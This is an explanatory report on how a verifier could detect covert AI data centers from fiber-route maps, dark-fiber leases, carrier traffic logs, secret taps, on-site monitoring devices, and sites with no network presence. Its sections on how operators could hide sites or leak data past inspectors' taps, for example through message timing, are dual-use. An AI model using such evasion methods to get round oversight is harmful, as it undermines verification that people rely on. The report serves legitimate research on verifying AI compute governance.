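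"InterTubes", a 2015 study of long-haul fiber in the US, began with detailed maps published by nine companies, which covered 267 cities and 512 conduits. It then checked these routes against public records, including agency filings, environmental impact statements, indefeasible right of use (IRU) agreements and the franchise agreements that cable companies sign with counties.

Next they added eleven companies whose maps showed which cities were linked but not the routes between them. They provisionally placed each link along the nearest road or railway, then searched for documents that would confirm or correct the guess. For Sprint's link between Los Angeles and San Francisco, a web search for the two cities and "fiber iru at&t sprint" turned up an agency filing, which showed that Sprint shared a route with AT&T and several others. A lease agreement showed that Cox used another company's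 fiber between two towns in Florida. Settlements of landowners' class actions over cables beside railway tracks revealed further routes.

The final map had 273 cities, 2,411 links and 542 conduits. The eleven companies added later contributed almost half the links but only 30 new conduits, because most of their cables ran through conduits already on the map. About 90% of the conduits held fiber from at least two of the 20 companies, and 12 held fiber from more than 17.

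This concentration helps a verifier. Companies rarely abandon conduits and are slow to build new ones, so a map of this kind stays useful for years and shows most of the routes a long link could follow. But it identifies the companies in a conduit, not their customers or the strands each customer uses. A covert site could use two fiber pairs in a correctly mapped conduit, beside cables from 18 other companies, without changing the map.

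Durairajan and colleagues also acknowledged that their map was incomplete. They checked it with traceroute, a tool that lists the routers a message passes through, and inferred the companies from the routers' names. Documents had identified 18 companies on the conduit between Portland and Seattle, and the router names pointed to 13 more. If those inferences are right, the documents missed about 40% of the companies using one of the busiest routes in the American West, even though those companies had no special reason to hide.

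Later projects cover more ground with less precision. Anderson et al. (2022) built a database of internet infrastructure in 210 countries, with 511 submarine cables and 8,323 land routes. Because many operators withhold exact paths for security reasons, they drew each land route as the shortest path along existing roads, railways and similar corridors. There is no authoritative record to check these routes against. The first version of the database lacked more than 80% of the locations that Anderson et al. found encoded in operators' router names. They expect operators to share less as government pressure increases.

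Undersea cables are much easier to map, and their owners generally announce them. Even a personal project, kmcd.dev's *internet map 2026* (2026), shows them along with the capacity of the connections between networks in each city.

Sahoo and Acharya (2026), in *Disjoint in Name Only*, asked how much public data can prove about whether two internet connections share a physical route. They write that complete data on paths remain unavailable outside the carriers, and that maps like InterTubes inherit errors from every step of the reconstruction. They therefore used coarser data, such as the buildings where 47 large network operators list equipment. In that data, 153 different pairs of operators share one campus in Marseille. A verifier can learn from such lists where networks meet, but not which fiber strands leave the building or where they go.

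Sahoo and Acharya also measured how often each clue appears when it shouldn't, which researchers rarely do with this kind of evidence. One plausible clue was that two networks' routes vanished from the internet within the same minute when a cable was damaged. They discarded it because it appeared in none of the 12 real cases they checked but in 44% of randomly shuffled comparisons. A search found no similar test of permits or leases.

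### The cable at Tysons Corner

These maps draw on records that companies created in the normal course of business, but a government can keep a line much more secret. Data Center Knowledge's *Some Fiber is Darker Than Others* (2009), a short trade-press report, relays a Washington Post account of builders who cut a fiber cable in 2000 at Tysons Corner, Virginia, a few miles from the CIA's headquarters. Men in suits arrived in black SUVs, and the developer, Aaron Georgelas, said they showed up "within seconds." Builders normally have to work out whose line they have hit.

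The evidence is one developer's recollection nine years later, and "within seconds" may be an exaggeration. It is also unclear whether the line was missing from the utility maps that builders consult or appeared on them under another name. The construction manager apparently did not know the line was important until he saw the response.

Secrecy made the line harder to protect, because crews can avoid a cable only if they know where it is. The cut and the conspicuous response revealed it to people without security clearances, who were free to talk to a newspaper. The risk of a cut is highest where many lines are buried close together. When Virginia extended a rail line through Tysons Corner, the project had to move more than 75 miles of conduit belonging to many companies, at a cost of $150 million.

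Most military fiber is not treated this way. In January 2023, the Army Test and Evaluation Command (2023) posted a notice about a fiber-optic installation on the US government's public contracting website and gave companies two weeks to respond. A verifier who searched procurement records would find plenty of routine work like this but, as the Tysons Corner line shows, could miss the few lines that matter most.

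### China's carriers and public notices

Durairajan and colleagues wrote that anyone could repeat their work in another country with similar source material, but China has much less of it. Three state-owned companies, China Telecom, China Unicom and China Mobile, run most of the country's long-distance network, so the state that a verifier would be checking also owns the carriers' inventories. Because the state owns urban land and village collectives own most rural land, China has few equivalents of the private easements and landowner lawsuits that exposed American routes.

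China also has many legitimate reasons to connect remote data centers to its cities. In February 2022, it launched a program called Eastern Data, Western Compute to move computing from the developed east to western regions with cheaper renewable power and cooler weather. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes a network of eight regional hubs and ten large data center clusters, which had attracted 43.5 billion yuan (about $6 billion) in direct investment by 2024. A related government plan aimed to keep the delay on data centers' internet connections under 20 milliseconds. Light travels about 4,000 km through fiber in that time, enough for a round trip to a site 2,000 km away, so a data center well inland could meet the target. National policy therefore encourages high-capacity links from data centers in Gansu or Inner Mongolia to the coast, and an observer would learn little about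 a site from finding one.

Outsiders have learned a good deal about China's AI data centers from open sources. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) identified 207 owned by Chinese organizations, 106 of them operating and 101 only announced. It recorded each one's address, computing capacity, owner and suppliers where possible. It also linked 856 organizations to the build-out and found that at least 88 had documented ties to China's military, its defense industry or organizations under American sanctions. Strider, which sells intelligence services, relied partly on proprietary data, so others can't fully check the results.

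The list includes only sites publicly announced before March 2025, so a covert site couldn't have been on it. It could still help a verifier check for innocent explanations, because if a new cable ends near a listed data center, that data center probably explains the cable.

Public documents sometimes reveal protected military cables in China, usually because the cables are in the way of a civilian construction project. In its *Tender Notice for Relocating Communications Lines at the Mayu Village Levee*, the office that manages the Yongding River in Beijing's Shijingshan district invited bids to move lines it labeled "defense communications." The work covered only about 200 meters of route but called for 15.84 km of optical cable, probably because the crew would install both temporary and final lines and may have had to replace several cables back to their nearest joints. The notice gave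 the number of new manholes and poles, but its description of the work did not identify the line's endpoints or users.

*Clarifying Matters on Relocating or Protecting Defense Communication Lines*, published by military Unit 69036, covers construction that threatens defense lines in Xinjiang and the Ali region of Tibet. The builder applies to the unit, which agrees to move a line only if protecting it in place isn't enough. If the unit approves, the builder hires and pays qualified designers and contractors. The rules cite China's law on protecting military facilities and apply to ducts, poles, antennas and markers as well as cables.

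China's military tries to avoid accidental cuts like the one at Tysons Corner by telling builders about some of its lines. An outside analyst can plot each notice as a point on a map, and many notices over several years might suggest a route. But the notices appear only where civilian construction meets a military line, so there would be few of them in the sparsely populated areas where a remote data center might be built.

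Some Chinese public bodies also own fiber that isn't part of a carrier's network. A tender from the Changning branch of Shanghai's Public Security Bureau (2026) sought a contractor to maintain about 3,025 km of cable in one city district. The network connects some 6,800 road-monitoring points, police stations, schools and 40 government departments. A carrier's customer list might not include such a network, but the maintenance contractor would have to keep its route diagrams and strand records up to date.

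A foreign verifier can collect Chinese tenders, announcements, company registrations and lists of declared data centers. Export records may help if the optical equipment comes from abroad, but Huawei and ZTE make it in China. Without an agreement, the verifier can't demand a carrier's inventory, leases, splice diagrams or repair logs, and would need an informant or an intercepted file to see them. China can also stop publishing tenders at any time. Their disappearance might be informative, but an analyst would struggle to tell whether a covert project or a general tightening of the rules had caused it.

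### How little a new lease proves

Even a verifier with a complete list of leases would have trouble picking out the one that served a secret data center, because legitimate demand for dark fiber is growing quickly. Zayo, a large American fiber company, analyzed what nearly 6,000 customers bought from it in 2025. According to Data Center Frontier's *Zayo, NVIDIA Build the Long-Haul Backbone for Distributed AI*, demand for long-haul dark fiber doubled in a year, and demand within cities grew by as much as 20 times in some markets with a lot of AI construction. The largest cloud companies and other carriers accounted for 95% of the long-haul purchases.

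Zayo sells fiber, so it benefits when customers and investors believe that demand is strong. Its figures also cover only its own sales in North America, so they can't show how common leases are in China or Russia. But Mauldin, whose figures on international traffic appeared earlier, also expects strong demand, with cloud, content and AI companies using nine times as much international bandwidth in 2035 as in 2025.

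Typical orders have grown too. Steve Smith, Zayo's chief executive, said in January 2026 that customers who used to need 12 to 24 fibers now typically need 48 to 72, according to RCR Wireless' *The big dig* (2026). Two covert sites training a trillion-parameter model together might need only two to four fibers, a small order by comparison.

New routes are easier to notice than new leases. Smith said new routes take two to four years to build, which leaves time for permits and announcements to accumulate. Zayo's new 622-mile route through Oregon and Nevada has 13 amplifier sites, or one about every 71 km, and the company has published its endpoints. Carriers that build routes to sell capacity want customers to know about them, while a state building one for a covert site would not. An unannounced route would therefore be suspicious in a country where carriers normally advertise.

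This example uses invented numbers to show how much a dark-fiber lease should change a verifier's estimate. An analyst has a list of 100 buildings with the power and cooling of a data center but no clear purpose, and judges from other evidence that 10 of them are covert AI sites. Five of the covert sites leased dark fiber in the past year, and the other five use lit services. Nine of the 90 other buildings also leased dark fiber. Five of the 14 buildings with a new lease are therefore covert, so learning of a lease raises a building's probability of being covert from 10% to 36%.

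If twice as many innocent buildings lease fiber, the analyst finds 18 innocent leases and the same five covert ones, so a lease raises the probability only to 22%. If the share of innocent buildings that lease fiber doubles again, to 40%, a lease raises it only to 12%. The evidence loses nearly all its value even though the covert sites haven't changed their behavior. Zayo's doubling may overstate this effect, since it may reflect larger orders from the same customers rather than leases at more buildings.

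The details of a lease can restore some of its value as evidence. A lease has fewer innocent explanations if it connects two buildings on the analyst's list. If 30% of the covert sites and 1% of the innocent buildings had such leases, the analyst would expect three covert buildings for every 0.9 innocent ones, so a building with such a lease would have a 77% probability of being covert.

Without a list of suspects, leases are almost useless for finding a covert site. If carriers in a large country sign 5,000 leases a year and one of them serves a covert site, an analyst who checks one lease per working day would need about 20 years to check them all. If cloud companies and carriers bought 95% of the leases, as in Zayo's sales, ignoring their purchases would leave 250. But that could also exclude the covert site's lease, because a carrier might well be the buyer on paper where the state owns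 the carriers.

### What an agreement could add

An agreement could make leases more informative by requiring each state to declare every dark-fiber lease that ends at a building with more than, say, 5 megawatts of power, along with the building at the other end. An undeclared lease would then be a violation in itself, and inspectors wouldn't have to prove what the fiber carried.

In the example above, 20% of the innocent buildings have leases, and nearly all of their operators would presumably declare them. If clerical errors left 1% of the innocent buildings with an undeclared lease, and the five covert sites with leases declared nothing, a building with an undeclared lease would have an 85% chance of being covert. Declarations would need audits because the verifier would still have to find the undeclared leases.

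Inspectors could choose a few amplifier sites or carrier buildings at random, count the strands in use and compare the count with the carrier's inventory and the state's declaration. Nuclear inspectors similarly compare a plant's accounts with the material they measure. A technician can tell whether a strand is carrying light, without reading the data, by bending it slightly and detecting the small amount that leaks out. Carriers might still object, because eavesdroppers can use the same leak to read the data.

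A state could falsify an inventory, particularly if it owned the carrier. But the false version would have to match the equipment in the huts, the test results and the repair crews' diagrams, any of which inspectors could ask to see. The agreement could also require the carrier to deposit a digital fingerprint of each page in advance, to stop it from rewriting its records once it knew where inspectors were going. The fingerprint is a short number calculated from the page's contents, and it changes if anyone alters an entry. Inspectors would then see only the pages for the place they visited.

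Security officials would probably object most strongly, because a complete fiber inventory would also help saboteurs and spies. Similar concerns arose over Sean Gorman, a doctoral student who mapped American infrastructure from unclassified information. According to Fox News' *Student Demonstrates That Some Information Is Too Much*, some national security experts wanted his project burned or classified. Rappaport writes in *On the Map* that the Department of Homeland Security took an interest before Gorman published his dissertation in 2004, and that he offered to put the more sensitive material in a separate report. The department later became one of the main clients of the company he founded. If a student's compilation of public records caused this much alarm, governments would be far more reluctant to give a rival the carriers' own files.

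States would therefore want to exempt military lines, which would leave a serious gap because a covert AI site might well belong to the military. As a compromise, they could disclose such lines only at the spot inspectors ask about, much as Unit 69036 does for builders. That would still reveal something about every protected line in the conduit, so even a state with nothing to hide about AI might refuse.

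Companies would have their own objections, because a lease can show competitors where a company plans to build. Audits would also take a lot of work. Zayo alone has thousands of customers, and inspectors would have to deal with every carrier in the country and the public bodies that own networks.

A rule about dark fiber would miss sites that can use a lit service instead, such as a lone site that trains on text and perhaps sites that use low-communication training. A declaration rule that covered lit services would also cover many hospitals, universities and factories. For lit connections, the carrier's most useful record is probably its log of how much data each customer sent and received, and when.

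## What can be learned from the traffic on a link

Traffic analysis means drawing conclusions from the volume, timing and endpoints of data without reading its content, so it can work even when the customer encrypts everything. A carrier's log of a lit service is the simplest material for it. But someone has to have a counter on the link or tap it, and the traffic that would most clearly point to training across several sites would probably run on fiber where only the data center's operator has counters.

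### Who can observe a link

Data crosses the public internet in packets. Each packet has a header with the numerical addresses of the sender and the receiver, and a payload with the data. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, and a packet often crosses several. Every network on the path can read the header, because its routers need the receiver's address to pass the packet on. For billing and troubleshooting, many networks also keep traffic summaries that list the two addresses, the number of bytes and the times. These networks often count only a sample of packets, so the summaries may miss small transfers.

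Outsiders see much less. Networks exchange routing announcements listing the blocks of addresses they can reach, and research projects collect and publish these announcements. Anyone can look up which organization registered a block of addresses, or run a traceroute to an address in it. These sources show which networks connect to each other, but not how much data they exchange.

A lit service may be an ordinary internet connection or a private line between two of the customer's buildings. Only the carrier's network handles data on a private line. The carrier knows where both ends are, and its equipment counts the bytes sent in each direction, usually recording them as five-minute averages. With dark fiber, only the customer has counters. Testing a strand for light doesn't show how much data it carries.

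Encryption hides the contents of packets. On the public internet, their addresses stay readable because networks need them to deliver the packets, and their sizes and timing are visible too. On a private link, the customer can also encrypt the headers, which contain the addresses. Optical equipment generally transmits light at a constant rate whether or not it has data to send, so someone who taps an encrypted fiber may learn its capacity but not how much traffic it carries.

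| | Public internet | Private line from a carrier | Dark fiber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can identify the two ends | Every network on the path | The carrier | The fiber's owner |
| Who can measure volume and timing | Every network on the path | The carrier | The customer, and sometimes a person who taps the strand |
| What encryption usually leaves | Addresses, packet sizes and timing | Volume and timing | Capacity, and sometimes volume and timing |
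| What internet measurements show outsiders | Which networks connect | Usually nothing | Nothing |

### How much escapes public measurement

Even the largest companies have many connections that outsiders can't see. In *How Cloud Traffic Goes Hiding*, Yeganeh, Durairajan and colleagues tried, without Amazon's help, to find every network that connects directly to Amazon's. In August 2018, they rented virtual machines in 15 of Amazon's regions and ran traceroutes for 16 days to 15.6 million addresses, one in every block of 256.

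One study found about 3,300 networks that connect directly to Amazon. Public routing data listed only 250 of them, so more than 90% were missing. The study put the hidden share of these connections at one third, but that figure seems to count only private connections and leave out those made at public exchanges, which are buildings where many networks meet to swap traffic.

The method couldn't detect customers' virtual private links to Amazon that use private addresses, because probes from another customer's machine can't reach them. Yeganeh and colleagues could also assign only about half of the connection points they found to a metropolitan area. The data are eight years old, so the numbers have surely changed.

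A covert site would be harder to study than Amazon's network. Yeganeh and colleagues could measure that network from the inside because Amazon rents computers to anyone, which a secret data center would not do. If a private line or dark fiber joins only two buildings, a traceroute from elsewhere would not normally cross it. The site's ordinary internet connection might use addresses that belong to its carrier, and public records would then list the carrier instead of the site.

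Watching the public exchanges wouldn't help much either. *Five Blind Men and the Internet* (2025), which compiled the traffic figures that exchanges publish, found a combined peak of more than 300 terabits per second. The study excluded private connections between networks and couldn't estimate what share of all internet traffic its total was. A single covert site with 3 gigabits per second of traffic would add 0.001% to that peak. Synchronous training of a trillion-parameter model between two sites, at 3.2 to 64 terabits per second, would add between 1% and 21%, which analysts would notice. But an operator needing that much capacity would use dark fiber, so none of the traffic would pass through an exchange.

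### What training traffic looks like

Sites that train synchronously send the same amount of data in both directions at every step. In the earlier trillion-parameter example, the link is busy for 250 milliseconds of every 5-second step and nearly idle for the rest. If the exchange overlaps with computing, the link instead carries a steady 3.2 terabits per second. Either way, the traffic continues day and night for weeks, except that it stops in both directions at once whenever a failure halts the run. With many thousands of chips, this can happen several times a day.

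Most other large transfers look different from training traffic. Backups go mainly one way, and traffic that people generate rises and falls with the time of day. The traffic from companies continuously copying databases between data centers is more similar, but its volume varies with customer activity. An analyst can also roughly estimate the model's size from the amount of data sent per step. If the gradient for each parameter takes 16 bits, 16 terabits per step means one trillion parameters. If the sites compress their gradients, this estimate is too low.

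The bursts are visible only if someone measures the link often enough. A five-minute average covers 60 steps of 5 seconds, so a carrier's usual log would show a flat 3.2 terabits per second whether or not the data came in bursts. The flat line would still be unusual, but an analyst couldn't work out the step length from it. A search found no published measurement of these bursts on a long-distance link, so this description is inferred from how the method works.

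Low-communication training leaves a smaller trace. INTELLECT-1 exchanged data every 38 minutes, and Covenant-72B did so for about 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training. But five-minute logs can show exchanges this far apart, even though they don't show the much larger bursts of synchronous training.

Repetition would help an analyst pick such pulses out of other traffic. A 38-minute cycle repeats about 1,140 times in 30 days. If the other traffic varies randomly, averaging all the cycles reduces that variation by a factor of about 34, so a pulse a tenth as large as the usual variation would be more than three times as large as what remained. This assumes a constant interval, but the interval in real runs drifts as machines fail or join. Many innocent programs also run on a schedule, although people tend to set them to round intervals, such as every hour.

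Developers keep changing their methods, so there is no single traffic pattern to look for. Google's newest method exchanges a small amount of data at every step, which would appear in a carrier's log as a thin, steady flow. At the 1.5 to 33 gigabits per second estimated earlier for a trillion-parameter model, each site would send between 16 and 360 terabytes a day. Large research universities and video companies also move that much.

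Kryś and colleagues considered a related case, in which a developer avoids a reporting threshold by dividing a training run among several cloud providers. They think the volume of data and the addresses that each group of chips communicates with might reveal the split, but that detection will be hard unless the providers share information. A single provider sees a customer exchanging data with an outside address but doesn't know what is behind it. If two providers compared their logs, they might notice that the data leaving one customer matched the data arriving at another in size and timing. Kryś and colleagues call work on such detection methods preliminary.

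For sites outside the commercial clouds, the carriers would have to compare the traffic. Matching works much better on a short list of sites than across a country. For example, 1,000 candidate sites form 499,500 pairs, so a test that wrongly matched one unrelated pair in 10,000 would flag about 50 pairs by mistake. Ten suspected sites form only 45 pairs, and the same test would probably flag none by mistake.

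Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concluded that regulators would have to rely on network monitoring and in-person checks for sites too small for other enforcement methods, and that they might still be unable to prove that a site had taken part in a larger training run.

### Secret taps on private lines

A state that can't get a carrier's logs would have to use national technical means, meaning the satellites, interception equipment and other sensors it operates without the other side's help. Intelligence agencies have tapped private lines before, and two of the best-known cases involved links their owners thought were safe.

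*NSA Infiltrates Links to Yahoo, Google Data Centers Worldwide, Snowden Documents Say* (Gellman and Soltani, October 2013) reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had broken into the links between each company's data centers, based on documents from former NSA contractor Edward Snowden and interviews with officials. According to DW's *NSA 'hacked Google, Yahoo data'* (2013), the NSA ran the program, called MUSCULAR, with its British counterpart GCHQ, and one document gave a count of around 181 million records. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Secretly Breaking Into Google, Yahoo Data Links* (2013) reported that Google's chief legal officer said he was outraged that the government had apparently intercepted data "from our private fiber networks."

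One of the NSA's slides sketched where the public internet met Google's internal network. Google encrypted users' data on the public side and removed the encryption at that point, so an eavesdropper could read much more on the private side. Google was already starting to encrypt its internal links when the story appeared, and Yahoo announced soon afterward that it would do the same. A similar tap today would probably yield much less content.

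For checking an AI agreement, the volume of traffic may matter more than its content. Copying 3.2 terabits per second in one direction would produce about 35 petabytes of data a day. A device that only counted the bytes sent in each millisecond would produce less than a gigabyte a day, and those counts would be enough to work out the length of a training step if the link's encryption left the volume visible.

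The older case is Operation Ivy Bells, in which American divers tapped a Soviet naval telephone cable on the floor of the Sea of Okhotsk. James Bradley, the Navy captain who proposed it, remembered signs along the Mississippi River warning boats not to anchor near cables, and reasoned that the Soviets would have put up similar ones. The submarine USS Halibut found the signs on the northern shore after a long search, and divers then located the cable. They attached a recorder about 20 feet long without piercing the casing, and returned for the tapes about once a month. According to Hackaday's *Spytech the Underwater Wire Tap* (2026), the Navy delivered recordings to the NSA for about a decade from 1972.

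That kind of recorder wouldn't work on fiber. Copper telephone cables leak a signal that nearby equipment can pick up, but glass leaks almost no light unless someone bends it, so a tapper has to reach the strand itself. On land, that usually means getting into a manhole, an amplifier site or a carrier's building.

In both cases, the agencies knew the target and its owner before they tapped anything. The NSA and GCHQ knew that Google and Yahoo had data centers and had to learn which fibers joined them. Gellman and Soltani didn't report where the interception took place. Bradley knew which Soviet bases had to communicate across the sea, and he used the anchoring signs to find the spot. The CIA also knew both ends of the line to Troitsk before tapping it. None of these operations led an agency to a facility it hadn't known about.

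Secret taps are therefore more useful for linking two suspected AI sites, or for confirming one, than for finding a site. They are also hard to use as evidence, since a tap is usually lost once the other side learns of it. Ivy Bells ended after a former NSA employee sold the secret to the Soviets, who recovered the recorder.

### Taps at declared sites

A tap is much easier to install when the operator agrees. Cankaya studied how to engineer such taps for declared AI data centers, where inspectors would put recording devices on every cable that leaves the building. Each device would record a message's time and header and calculate a digital fingerprint, a short number derived from the message's contents. The inspectors would receive only the headers and fingerprints, and the operator would store the data.

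Later, the inspectors can pick any fingerprint and require the operator to send the data behind it to a secure facility. Computers there check that the data matches the fingerprint and fits the work the operator declared, without showing the data to the inspectors. The operator can also put a splitter on the cable that carries the fingerprints out and see every bit the inspectors receive, so neither side has to trust the other's equipment.

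The monitoring devices cost little compared with the data center. Even with Cankaya's hundredfold safety margin for traffic, a site with 200,000 chips would need about 150 processors at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each. Together these would cost $885,000, or about 0.01% of the $9.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates xAI's Colossus 1 cost. This covers only materials, not inspectors' salaries or the secure facility. Tapping the internal network between the chips would be more expensive, at up to about 1.5% of the data center's cost, and the devices there could record only random samples.

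Stock exchanges already use similar equipment. The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse has installed dozens of devices that record traders' traffic with precise timestamps. No one has demonstrated the full system at an AI data center, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a first version in a few months.

The two papers differ on whether the data at a site's boundary is readable. Cankaya writes that providers usually remove users' encryption before the data reaches the data center, so it often arrives as plain text. Cankaya and colleagues assume that it arrives encrypted, because large companies now encrypt traffic between their own sites. At a declared site this matters little, because the operator can hand over the keys once they are no longer in use, but a spy outside the site doesn't get them.

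An operator might hide information in details that a fingerprint can't check, such as the exact timing of messages. Cankaya and colleagues' design counters this by resending each message at a new time and replacing the adjustable parts of its header with random numbers that both sides help to generate. Cankaya roughly estimates that about 100 bits per second could still leak out, and he says the estimate needs testing. At that speed, sending the published weights of Kimi K3 would take about 4,000 years. These taps could also check compliance with the limits on outside bandwidth that Scher and Thiergart propose for known sites.

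All of this depends on knowing where the building is and being allowed in. Cankaya and colleagues assume that inspectors physically monitor the site so that no cable can bypass the devices, and they exclude undeclared computing from their work. A tap at a declared site could expose a covert one only if the two exchanged data. For example, an operator might train a model in secret and send the weights to a declared data center that serves users. The devices there would record an incoming file of a terabyte or more, and the operator would have to explain where it came from.

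### Silence as a sign

A site that draws tens of megawatts but has almost no presence on the internet might look suspicious for that reason. A possible precedent is the house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where American forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011. A declassified CIA account (2022) lists the lack of phone and internet connections among the compound's security features, along with high walls, opaque windows and residents who burned their trash. The property was worth about $1 million, and its two owners had no obvious source of wealth.

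The 9/11 Memorial's *The President Considers* describes how bin Laden's courier, rather than the missing lines, led intelligence agencies to the house. An intercepted phone call helped them find him in Peshawar in 2010, and he unknowingly led them to the compound. A news story in Kompas (2011) adds that officials had known about the house for years, but had always expected bin Laden to surround himself with armed guards and saw none there. The house had therefore seemed less interesting until the missing lines later drew attention to it.

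After the courier's visit, the missing lines "evidently bolstered" the CIA's suspicions, according to Computerworld's *Bin Laden villa lacked internet phone service*. Pakistan had only about two fixed telephone lines for every 100 people, so most houses had none. The lack of one was odd only because the house was so expensive.

The residents' use of mobile phones was probably better evidence than the house's lack of a line. According to Deccan Herald's *A catch up phone call*, they drove about 90 minutes from the house before putting a battery in a phone. A poor connection or a dislike of telephones could explain the missing line, but few innocent people would go to that much trouble over a call.

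The officials disagreed widely even after considering all the evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, report that estimates of the chance that bin Laden was in the house ranged from 30 or 40% to 95%, and that President Obama settled on about 50%. They argue that 69%, the plain average of four of the estimates, would have been a better summary if all four were equally credible. They also note that much of the evidence was consistent with someone else living there, such as another terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse. Any of those people might also have avoided telephones. A search found no account that estimated how much the missing lines alone mattered as evidence.

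Silence is most informative when an analyst knows what is normal. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that articles on nuclear fission had disappeared from American journals, and he wrote to Stalin that the United States was probably working on a bomb. He was right, and his inference was strong because the same scientists had been publishing on the subject until shortly before. A verifier has no record of past traffic for a new building, so silence on its link is weaker evidence.

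There is also no good reason to assume that a covert data center sends no traffic. A site that trains on text can buy a lit service under an ordinary company's name. If analysts find no trace of the site in routing data, that shows only that it doesn't run its own public network, and most hospitals, factories and warehouses don't either. Analysts would need the carrier's records to know that the building had no connection.

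Some innocent sites use many megawatts of power and very little bandwidth. Aluminum smelters and steel mills do, but their buildings are easy to tell apart from a data center. Cryptocurrency mines are harder to distinguish because they also have rows of specialized chips and large cooling systems.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verifier has a list of 45 unexplained buildings with the power and cooling of a data center, and that five are covert AI sites. Three of the five have no visible network presence, and neither do 12 of the 40 innocent buildings. A building on the list has an 11% chance of being a covert AI site, which rises to 20% if it has no visible network presence. If 10 of those 12 innocent buildings are cryptocurrency mines and the verifier can rule them out by other means, the chance for each remaining building with no visible network presence rises much further, to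 60%.

An agreement could make silence easier to test by letting the verifier ask which carrier serves a building and how much capacity the building buys. If the state replied that the building had no outside connection, and inspectors then found a working fiber in the basement, the false answer would be better evidence of a covert site than either the silence or the fiber.
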